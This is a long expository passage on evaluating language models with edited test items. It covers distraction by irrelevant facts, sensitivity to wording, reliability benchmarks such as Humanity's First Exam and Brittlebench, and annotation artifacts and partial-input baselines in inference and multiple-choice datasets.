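Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant facts to 100 easy GSM8K problems. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides. Some of the added sentences fitted the problem's topic, while others gave unrelated details such as a person's shoe size. Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 95% of the original problems, 80.7% with an off-topic sentence and 63.1% with an on-topic one. The larger drop for on-topic sentences is what one would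 expect if the model was trying to use each fact. But the off-topic sentences also lowered its accuracy by about 14 percentage points, even though there is no good reason to use a shoe size when counting tickets.

### Matching people's answers or matching their reasoning

Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute over whether models can reason about beliefs arises because some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches those answers by the same computation.

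If a model used the same process as people to judge what someone believes from what that person does, it would agree with people on every item, apart from random slips. But agreement on the standard items does not show that the processes are the same, as Ullman's example of the memorised multiplication table illustrates. A model's failures on edited stories therefore do not contradict its agreement with people on standard ones, but they suggest that it computes its answers differently.

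They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. A child who reaches for her own forehead apparently recognises herself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot passes. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that either the robot recognises itself or the test is no good for people. The test may work well for people, because they do not follow the engineer's rule.

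Ullman, who made the sceptical case in the previous section, is one of the three authors, and the distinction supports part of that case. But he and his colleagues also accept that a model can fail an edited story even if it can reason about beliefs. When an edit makes the bag transparent, the reader has to know what transparency implies and combine that with what the character sees, and a model might fail at this step. People also do worse on such altered stories, though still considerably better than models. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring human accuracy instead of assuming that it is perfect.

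A model that reasons differently from people is not necessarily defective, either. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model could add numbers by an algorithm that no person uses and still be good at addition, as long as the algorithm works in general. A pocket calculator does not add as people do, yet it would still answer correctly after any change to the numbers in a sum. Failures on edited items are therefore most useful as evidence about whether a model's method generalises, rather than whether it is human.

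### Can anyone refute these explanations?

One objection to this view is that if a model's defenders may choose the task demand after seeing the failure, they can excuse any failure, and no result can count against the model. Hu and Frank themselves say that their concept of a task demand is informal.

The explanation becomes testable if its defenders name the task demand beforehand and predict which control edit will restore the model's performance. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend that testers list each task's demands and include control conditions for them.

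Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, describe a statistical method, the cognitive diagnostic model, that makes such predictions exact. The model lists the skills that each item requires. In the simplest version, a solver who has all of those skills answers correctly except for an occasional slip, while a solver who lacks any of them succeeds only by guessing or by using a shortcut.

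Suppose that an edit gives Maria 14 boxes of 48 pencils and has her brother give her 85 more, so that the answer is 757. A model gets it wrong. It may have misunderstood who gave pencils to whom, or it may have failed at the multiplication. Assume that a solver with all the required skills slips 5% of the time, and one who lacks a skill still succeeds 10% of the time. The chances of a correct answer are then:

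| Item | Understands the story but cannot do the multiplication | Can do the multiplication but misunderstands the story |
|---|---|---|
| Edited item: 14 boxes of 48, brother gives her 85 | 10% | 10% |
| Control: 14 × 48 + 85, with no story | 10% | 95% |
| Control: 4 boxes of 6, brother gives her 5 | 95% | 10% |

Failure on the edited item does not favour either explanation. But if the model also fails the bare sum and passes the story with small numbers, the results are 171 times as likely under the first explanation, that multiplication was to blame, as under the second. The opposite pattern would favour the second explanation just as strongly. These figures treat the three answers as independent given the model's skills. Jo and Wilson warn that language models' errors shift systematically with wording, so the true ratio would probably be smaller.

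Researchers have tested several explanations of this kind. In one case that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people had outperformed models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. The psychologist Andrew Lampinen suspected that the missing context explained the gap, so he gave the models a few examples. The models then did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the people had received training too.

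*Recitation over Reasoning* tested whether models treat an edit as a typing error and answer the question they think the user meant. In one original problem, two cars drive towards each other and the model must say when they will meet. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The researchers told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal wording. If the models had been failing because they assumed a typing error, this instruction should have restored most of the lost accuracy. On average, the gap between the original and edited problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. OpenAI's o1 gained more than most, rising from 29.87% to 41.01% on the edited problems, but this was still well below its 86.08% on the originals.

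Shi and colleagues similarly tested the idea that models assume every fact is relevant by adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." Codex's average accuracy on the problems with added sentences rose from 72.4% to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost. A general instruction to solve grade-school math problems made no significant difference on its own, so the permission to ignore facts seems to have helped.

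*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) found no consistent benefit from such an instruction with a chat version of Llama 2 70B. Having the model extract the relevant parts of the problem before solving it did help, raising accuracy by about 10% to 12%. This suggests that the model could often identify the relevant facts as a separate task but had trouble doing so while solving the problem, which fits an auxiliary demand better than a cooperative reading. Either explanation may matter less for newer models. *Revisiting GSM Symbolic: Do 2026 Frontier Models Still Fail* found accuracy drops statistically indistinguishable from zero once auditors had kept only the truly irrelevant clauses.

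Psychologists have also tested the cooperative explanation of the Moses illusion, which is that people notice the wrong name but answer anyway because they assume the experimenter wants an answer. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students a multiple-choice version with "can't say" among the options, and warned them that some questions might be unanswerable. The students still gave the expected wrong answer to 49% of the altered questions. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

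These results count strongly against the cooperative explanation, but they do not show that the students lacked the knowledge. A separate group from the same student population answered 69.7% of direct questions about the relevant facts correctly. Similarly, ruling out one demand as the cause of a model's failure does not show that the model lacks the ability, because another demand may have interfered. Anyone who proposes another demand must then predict a new control edit that will restore performance.

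## The view that sensitivity to wording matters whatever it says about reasoning

Some researchers think sensitivity to wording matters whether or not a failure on an edited item shows missing reasoning. If a model answers a question correctly but misses it when a typo is added, people cannot rely on that model, however it reached the first answer. Testers can measure how often this happens without a theory of what goes on inside the model. *POSIX* (2024) holds that users generally prefer the less sensitive of two models even when both do about equally well on standard benchmarks.

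Unreliability matters most in work with many steps. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single attempt can fail most multi-step tasks because its errors accumulate. If each step independently succeeds 97% of the time, a 23-step job will finish without an error slightly less than half the time.

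### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of reliability called Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models, then wrote their own questions on basic skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following formatting rules. For one question, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture of coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. For another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a pictured neon sign.

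Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as one question plus three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. Some of these changes are larger than a minimal edit. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, or 16 times in total.

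Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best did almost perfectly by the usual measures and noticeably worse by the strict one:

| Measure | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved at least once | 100% |
| Families with all 16 answers correct | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single attempts and 92.4% of families correct. Faisal also gives single-attempt scores of 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest score in the top five's range, 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7% of families entirely right, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%. Every model solved more families at least once than it solved on all attempts, and the difference was anywhere from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

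These figures do not measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had missed at least once in four attempts, and where a failure would look absurd to an onlooker. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a company's models share weaknesses, this selection may have made the exam a little harder for Google's and Anthropic's new models than for OpenAI's.

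Human raters also make mistakes on the exam, and Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models. At least three of four raters answered each family's starting question correctly. A person with 90.8% accuracy on every prompt and independent errors would get all four prompts in a family right about 68% of the time.

### How 97% accuracy becomes 61% or 90%

If a model has a 97% chance of answering any prompt correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%.

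Now suppose that the same model never errs on 90% of families and is right only 70% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy on a single attempt is still 97%, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97. But it now gets about 90% of families entirely right, since nearly all of its errors fall in the remaining tenth. The two patterns also call for different remedies. Asking three times and taking the majority answer nearly eliminates scattered errors but does little about concentrated ones:

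| | Errors scattered evenly | Errors concentrated in a tenth of families |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 97% | 97% |
| Families with all 16 answers correct | 61% | 90% |
| Accuracy with a majority vote of three attempts | 99.7% | 97.8% |

The real results look more like the second pattern. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered, its 97.8% accuracy would have left about 70% of families faultless, but 92.4% were. If all its errors fell in the other 7.6% of families, it answered roughly 29% of the prompts in those families incorrectly. This clustering is also why DeepMind calculates its margins of error by resampling whole families instead of single prompts.

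Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. According to Rojas, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions and paths, and 23% from miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

The exam is therefore better evidence about reliability on simple questions than about sensitivity to wording. A low score does not show whether a model failed a family of questions because a variation confused it, because it gave different answers to an identical prompt, or because it cannot read a certain kind of picture.

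### Separating wording from difficulty

*Brittlebench*, which first appeared in March 2026, is an attempt to measure the effect of wording by itself. Romanou and colleagues took eight established benchmarks, including GSM8K, and made versions of each question with typing errors, odd spacing, added phrases or paraphrases. They gave every answer a 1 if it was correct and a 0 if it was not. The variance of these marks has two parts:

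total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the share of total variance in correctness that occurs within questions rather than between them. Variance within a question is high when a model gets it right in some versions and wrong in others, while variance between questions is high when the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong.

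Three hypothetical models each answer ten questions, with every question worded in ten versions. Each model gets 80% of the answers right, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three.

| Pattern of answers | Variance between questions | Variance within a question | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions always right, two always wrong | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |
| Six questions always right, four right in half the versions | 0.06 | 0.10 | 62.5% |
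| Every question right in eight versions out of ten | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |

Romanou and colleagues found scores of roughly 50% for most of the six open models they tested, and scores above about 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models from 2025.

They ran each version only once, so the score counts random variation between runs as an effect of wording. The model in the last row of the table might be unaffected by wording but fail a random fifth of its attempts. They therefore treat the within-question variance as an upper bound on the effect of the edits. A high score also need not mean many errors, since a model that is right 99% of the time would score 100% if its errors were scattered evenly.

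The loss of accuracy is easier to interpret. The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

| Model | Word-level changes such as typing errors | Symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
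| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, these models coped well with paraphrases, which most people would take "a change of wording" to mean. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Picking the most harmful edit of each type also inflates the drops somewhat, because chance alone will make one edit look worse than the others.

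A single type of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Edits involving quotation marks and blank lines changed the ranking more. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.63 to 0.67, where 1 would mean no change.

### Ignoring some edits and responding to others

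A model can be consistent without being reliable. A model that answered 19 to every version of Maria's pencil problem would be consistent, but wrong whenever her brother gave *her* the pencils. Ismailov and Asanova argue that a good model needs *differential sensitivity*, meaning that it ignores harmless edits and responds to meaningful ones.

A simple measure would be the share of answers that change after edits that should change them, minus the share that change after edits that should not. A model that always answers 19 would score zero (0% − 0%), and so would a model that changes its answer after every edit (100% − 100%). Only a model that tells the two kinds of edit apart would score close to 100%. Researchers would still need to check separately that its new answers were correct.

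Besides swapping words such as "max" and "min", Ismailov and Asanova deleted words from 50 programming problems in ten steps. The models' code still passed the original tests about 85% of the time, close to their success rate on the complete problems. Ismailov and Asanova report removing 90% of the text by the last step, but their method section describes deleting 10% of the *remaining* words at each step, which would leave about 35%. Much of the models' success depended on the function's name, which often described the task. When the function had a neutral name, the median pass rate after the last deletion was 65%.

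It is unclear whether passing these tests is a good result. Ismailov and Asanova call the deletions harmless noise in one place but describe the models as too robust to them in another. A programmer given a fragment of a description and a function called "count_segments" might reasonably write the obvious code or ask for the missing details, but only the code would pass the tests.

Ismailov and Asanova's third type of edit replaced ordinary words with technical ones. In one problem, the task is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". Later versions replaced "characters" with "glyphs", "phonemes" (the units of sound in speech) and other terms. All the models kept splitting the text at its spaces, and Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt. But "non-space phonemes" has no clear meaning in a written text, and splitting at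 the spaces arguably still gives the right count.

### When scoring creates the sensitivity

Some apparent sensitivity to wording arises because the scoring method marks correct answers as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions that differed in phrasing, in the labels on the answer options and in how the model should reply. The questions stayed the same.

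The researchers compared two ways of scoring. The rigid method used the probabilities that a model assigned to the listed options or, for open questions, a program that extracted the answer from the reply. In the flexible method, another language model judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma 2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With flexible scoring, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

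Automatic scoring isn't always this fragile. For MATH, the extraction program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and its results were about as stable as the language-model judge's.

Hu and Frank found that reading a model's probabilities could reveal abilities that did not show in its written answers. On ARC-Challenge, however, rigid scoring based on probabilities lowered models' average accuracy. The results probably differ because Hu and Frank studied base models, while Hua and colleagues studied models with further training in following instructions, which are better at answering in words. A tester therefore has to choose a scoring method that suits the model.

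Hua and colleagues conclude that reported sensitivity may be more a product of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their human check supports a more limited claim. Annotators judged replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under 12 versions of the instructions. Their verdict stayed the same across all 12 versions for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, replies were right under some versions and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Average accuracy can remain stable when gains on some questions offset losses on others, but that does not help someone who needs the answer to one particular question.

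A correct answer in the wrong format can also be a fault. If software needs the letter B and the model outputs "the second option", the software may stop working even though a person would understand the answer. Testers can report wrong answers and badly formatted answers separately, since only some users will care about formatting.

### Which validity conditions still apply

A tester who only wants to know how often a model answers correctly can largely drop the isolation condition. If longer numbers make a model miscount Maria's pencils, the user gets a wrong total whether the story or the multiplication caused the error. To blame the wording, however, the tester again needs both the isolation condition and a second run of the original item.

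Tests of sensitivity to wording need answer validity as much as tests of reasoning do. If a model answers 7 instead of 19 because Maria is keeping two boxes for her sister, that does not show that the model is unreliable. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check samples of every type of edit, and three experts check the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information. Broken questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors, although these checks do not measure how often people would answer the edited questions correctly.

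If the aim is to measure how wording affects accuracy in real use, edited items should resemble the messages users send, including their spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences. Missing letters are common, but stray quotation marks around a question are presumably rare. To estimate an edit's practical effect, a tester must also know how often it occurs. If typing errors lower accuracy by 6 percentage points and appear in a fifth of messages, they reduce overall accuracy by 1.2 points.

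## Do edits remove unintended cues or add new ones?

Minimal edits became popular partly because researchers had found that annotation artifacts (unintended clues in the data) let models answer many test questions correctly after reading only part of them. Edits can make those clues useless, but the editors' own habits can leave new ones.

### A classifier that read half of each item

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). The main dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs. Its creators gave online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For a caption about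 a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on hypotheses without their premises. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, even though a hypothesis alone doesn't show whether an unseen premise contradicts it. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the program scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label. Researchers call this kind of test a *partial-input baseline*.

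The program succeeded because the workers had fallen into habits:

| Label | Telltale words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument | Replacing a detail with something vaguer |
| Neutral | tall, favorite, because | Adding a plausible detail or motive |
| Contradiction | nobody, sleeping, cat | Denying the caption or naming something incompatible with it |

"Cat" probably signalled contradiction because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of the other habits. Their example paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors."

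Deleting the easy items does not solve the problem. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such words across the labels instead. One way is to edit an item so that the word stays but the answer changes.

### Contrast sets

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues edited items from ten datasets and called each group of edited versions of an item a *contrast set*. One dataset tests whether a program can work out the grammar of a sentence such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders", where "with" attaches to "talks". The editors changed the ending to "with great urgency", so that "with" attaches to "demanded". A program that relies only on the words "demanded talks with" will analyse both sentences the same way and get one wrong.

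The editors were language-processing researchers, usually the people who had built the dataset. A typical edit took one to three minutes. They avoided checking a model's answers while editing, because that would have steered them towards that model's weaknesses.

The models lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points on the edited items. These were models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which had trained on each dataset's own examples, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. For four of the datasets, Gardner and colleagues also tested people:

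| Dataset | Task | Model's drop, in points | People's drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| ROPES | Apply a described cause and effect to a new situation | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The people who answered the questions were the researchers, but none of them answered items they had edited. On Quoref, their scores fell by almost half as many points as the model's, so some of the model's drop there was probably because the edited questions were harder or less clear.

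DROP, the reading-comprehension dataset on which the model's score fell 25.7 points, has no human scores. Its editors deliberately added reasoning steps to some questions, which breaks the isolation condition. The extra steps cannot explain the whole decline, because the model scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and only 47.3 on questions where the editors had changed the order of events.

### Does a model with the whole item ignore half of it?

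A high partial-input score shows that a model *could* do well without the premise, not that it ignores the premise when given one. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models do ignore it. They chose items that a model without the premise, or a simple word-counting model, had answered correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed and left the hypothesis alone.

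In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this because it has her walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. The hypothesis itself is unchanged, so any words in it that hinted at the original label now suggest the wrong one.

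A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI items, including those with artifacts, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model therefore used the premise much of the time, even though its training data often did not require it to. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, a 2023 study of more tasks and datasets, found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

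Srikanth and Rudinger also checked whether their rewritten premises had introduced obvious new clues. A word-counting model given both sentences scored only 16% on the edited SNLI items, so simple word patterns were not enough to predict the new answers.

### Why no single word should predict the answer

Gururangan and colleagues looked for words with a strong link to one label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a weak link is a flaw in a test of language understanding. It calls a task a *competency problem* if no word by itself makes one answer more likely than another. For example, "amazing" can appear in a negative film review ("an amazing waste of money"), so a reader needs the words around it to tell whether the review is positive.

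They use a simple model of how bias enters a dataset. Suppose there are two labels, positive and negative, and that "amazing" would appear equally often with each in unbiased data. A person collects examples one at a time. When a negative example contains "amazing", it seems odd, and the person discards it with probability *r* and draws another. Of every 200 examples with the word, the person keeps all 100 positive ones and 100 × (1 − *r*) of the negative ones. The share of positive examples among those that remain is:

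P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With no bias, *r* is 0 and the share is 50%. If the person discards every negative example with the word, *r* is 1 and the share is 100%. Real collectors do not literally work this way, and *Competency Problems* presents the model only as an approximation of the result.

To decide whether a word's share is suspiciously far from 50%, a researcher can calculate a z-score, which measures the distance in units of the variation expected by chance:

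z = (observed share − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs. If *r* = 0.2, the expected share is 1/1.8, or about 55.6%. With 100 occurrences, z is about 1.1, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 occurrences, z is about 3.5, which would be very unlikely by chance if the researcher had tested only that word.

But if a researcher tested 28,000 harmless words, about the number in SNLI, and allowed each a 1% chance of a false alarm, around 280 would look biased. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues therefore use a much stricter threshold. In the two-label example, a word would need a z of about 5 to count as biased, which requires it to occur roughly 2,000 times.

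Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. The share stays near 55.6% however many examples the person collects. A model trained on a large dataset can therefore pick up cues that are too faint for a person to notice. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the strongest statistical evidence of a link to the neutral label.

The assumption behind the test is debatable. In real film reviews, "amazing" usually does signal praise, and a model that uses this will classify reviews better. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues accept this, but say such a model has learned how people write reviews rather than how words combine into meaning. Some links also exist for good linguistic reasons. In the sentence-grammar data, a phrase with "of" almost never goes with the verb "have", because English grammar rarely allows it. A high z-score is better treated as a reason to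 inspect a word than as proof that the dataset is faulty.

### When edits remove a cue

The same model can predict what edits do to a biased word. Two more quantities matter, both calculated over the edited items that contain the word. The *edit sensitivity*, *s*, is the probability that the edit changed the correct label. The other quantity, *e*, is the probability that the editor added the word, as opposed to finding it already there. *Competency Problems* derives the share of positive labels among these items:

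P(positive | word) = [1 − *r*(*s* − *es* + *e*/2)] / (2 − *r*)

Suppose again that *r* = 0.2, and that "amazing" was in all of these items before the edits, so *e* = 0:

| How often the edits change the label | Share of positive labels among edited items with "amazing" |
|---|---|
| Never (*s* = 0) | 55.6% |
| Half the time (*s* = 0.5) | 50% |
| Always (*s* = 1) | 44.4% |

The original bias remains if the edits never change the label, disappears if they change it half the time, and reverses if they always change it, so that "amazing" becomes a sign of a negative review. The formula also gives 50% if the original data had no bias (*r* = 0) or if the editor added every occurrence of the word (*e* = 1). The second case is impractical because editors would have to add every word to every item that lacked it.

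This result applies to the edited items scored on their own. If a tester scores each original together with one edited version that keeps "amazing" and reverses the label, the 55.6% and the 44.4% average to 50%, so a rule that looks only at that word gains nothing across the pairs. This is a good reason to give credit only when a model gets both versions right.

The formula also assumes that whether the label changes is independent of which words the editor changes. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues say that human editors cannot realistically meet this condition, since people choose words because those words change the answer. They recommend treating the result as a guideline by changing the label about half the time and checking the edited items for new patterns.

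They compared two of the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the typical word had an edit sensitivity of 0.43, close to one half. Many words in the original questions had a suspicious link to "yes", but almost none did in the edited questions. The contrast set has only 339 questions, so the comparison could easily have missed a mild bias.

The edits to the IMDb film reviews always changed the label, and words were about as strongly linked to labels afterwards as before. One edit suggests why. The original review said the film's "premise is promising" but that it "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. The edited version called the premise "perfect" and the jokes "hilarious", and said the film "creates a deep connection". A program that only counted positive and negative words would probably label both versions correctly.

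### How an editor's habit becomes a cue

Edits can add a cue that the original data lacked. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements about short passages, and none of the statements contains "not". An editor reverses every true statement by adding "not" and every false one by replacing a noun. A model could then score 100% on the edited statements without reading the passages, by answering "false" if a statement contains "not" and "true" otherwise. The same rule would score 50% on the originals, because it would answer "true" every time.

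The editor could prevent this by sometimes adding "not" without changing the answer. If a passage says that a red bridge is closed, changing "The bridge is open" to "The bridge is not open" makes a false statement true. Changing "The bridge is red" to "The bridge is red, not blue" leaves a true statement true. The second edit also works as a control, because a model that changes its answer whenever "not" is added will get it wrong.

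Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a milder form of this problem in real edits. Earlier researchers had asked online workers to change SNLI items as little as possible while changing the correct label, hoping that models would learn from the pairs which words mattered. A negation such as "no" or "not" in the hypothesis already predicted contradiction in the original items, and it did so more strongly after the edits. Hypotheses that shared nearly all their words with the premise also became even more likely to be entailed.

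Joshi and He then tested models on hypotheses from MultiNLI that contained a negation but did not contradict the premise. A model trained on original SNLI items got 63.3% of them right, and one trained on the same number of items, including edited ones, got 55.7%. The edits had made the model rely more on negation as a sign of contradiction, although they were supposed to weaken that clue.

Edits that lack variety cause a related problem. If editors always change "eating" to "drinking", a model can learn to compare verbs and ignore everything else. It will then miss a change from "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained models on one type at a time. A model trained on insertions of words or short phrases scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. A model trained on unedited items scored 69.3% on the negation edits.

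These results mainly concern edits used for training. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, a 2020 paper on the same kind of data, found that training on edited examples had no advantage over training on an equal amount of ordinary data, but still described expert edits as useful for testing. A test with only one type of edit has a similar weakness, though, because it can't detect a shortcut that still gives correct answers after that type of edit.

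### Cues in text written by language models

Many recent tests use edits written by a language model, which avoids the habits of online workers but may introduce others. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B the instructions given to the SNLI workers. A classifier given only the resulting hypotheses predicted the correct label for 86% to 96% of them, depending on the model that wrote them. The same kind of classifier scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses.

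The models repeated themselves far more than people did. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a set of about 134,000 hypotheses, mostly to contradict a caption about some other activity. Its labels were still generally correct. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those in SNLI. Checking the labels one by one would therefore not have revealed the repetition, which is visible only across many items.

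These were whole, unfiltered sentences from older models. A minimal edit leaves less room to repeat stock phrases, and newer models may write with more variety. Few studies seem to have looked for new cues in minimal edits by current models.

Researchers also use language models to remove clues. In one example from *UNMASK* (2026), the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis is that neither may. The contrast between "both" and "neither" gives away the contradiction, as does the negation. The system rewrote the hypothesis to remove these and two other clues while keeping the contradiction. This method addresses clues that someone has already listed, but the rewritten sentences may share new ones. A tester can check for these by training another partial-input classifier on the rewritten sentences.

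### Models that never trained on the dataset

The classifiers described so far learned their cues from thousands of labelled examples in the same dataset. A general-purpose model usually answers test questions without such training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to associate "cat" with contradiction. A public dataset might still have been in its training data. The model may also pick up a pattern from worked examples in the prompt, or use cues that require no knowledge of the dataset.

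Multiple-choice tests provide the best evidence of this. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options without the question, along with 5 to 25 worked examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, a four-option test of everyday knowledge. People had written its correct answers and a model had written the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the answers away. The same could happen in an edited item if the editor's style differs noticeably from the original text's. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) therefore advises having the same person or model write every part of a question.

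Models do not need worked examples to do better than guessing from the answer options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models only the options, with no examples, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right, where guessing would give about 25%.

Some of this success came from real knowledge. In their written reasoning, the models often guessed what the missing question was and then answered it. On the science test, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. A high partial-input score is therefore weaker evidence of a flawed test for a modern model than it was for a word-counting program in 2018.

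Other successes did rest on shallow clues. In one question, the options for best demonstrating an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. The researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", which is also correct. The model then chose the glass bottle as the odd one out. The edit had removed a clue to the right answer but left one to a wrong answer, which could also distort a score.

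A tester can avoid writing new text. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched existing tests for questions that could share two options but had different answers. For instance, "the sun" is correct for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that ignores the questions can do no better than chance on such pairs, whatever clues the options contain. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these 820 questions as on the original tests, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91. The original rankings evidently did not depend much on clues in the options, though such clues could still have raised all the models' original scores by a similar amount.

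A partial-input check also has to suit the model. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored 21% to 29% when they saw just the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. It concludes that the dataset is free of simple artifacts. But these are F1 scores, which combine the share of a label's items that a model finds with how often the model is right when it gives that label. If the labels are equally common and the F1 scores are averaged across them, a model that sensibly answers "neutral" whenever the premise is missing will score about 17%, whether or not the data contains clues. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a stricter check.

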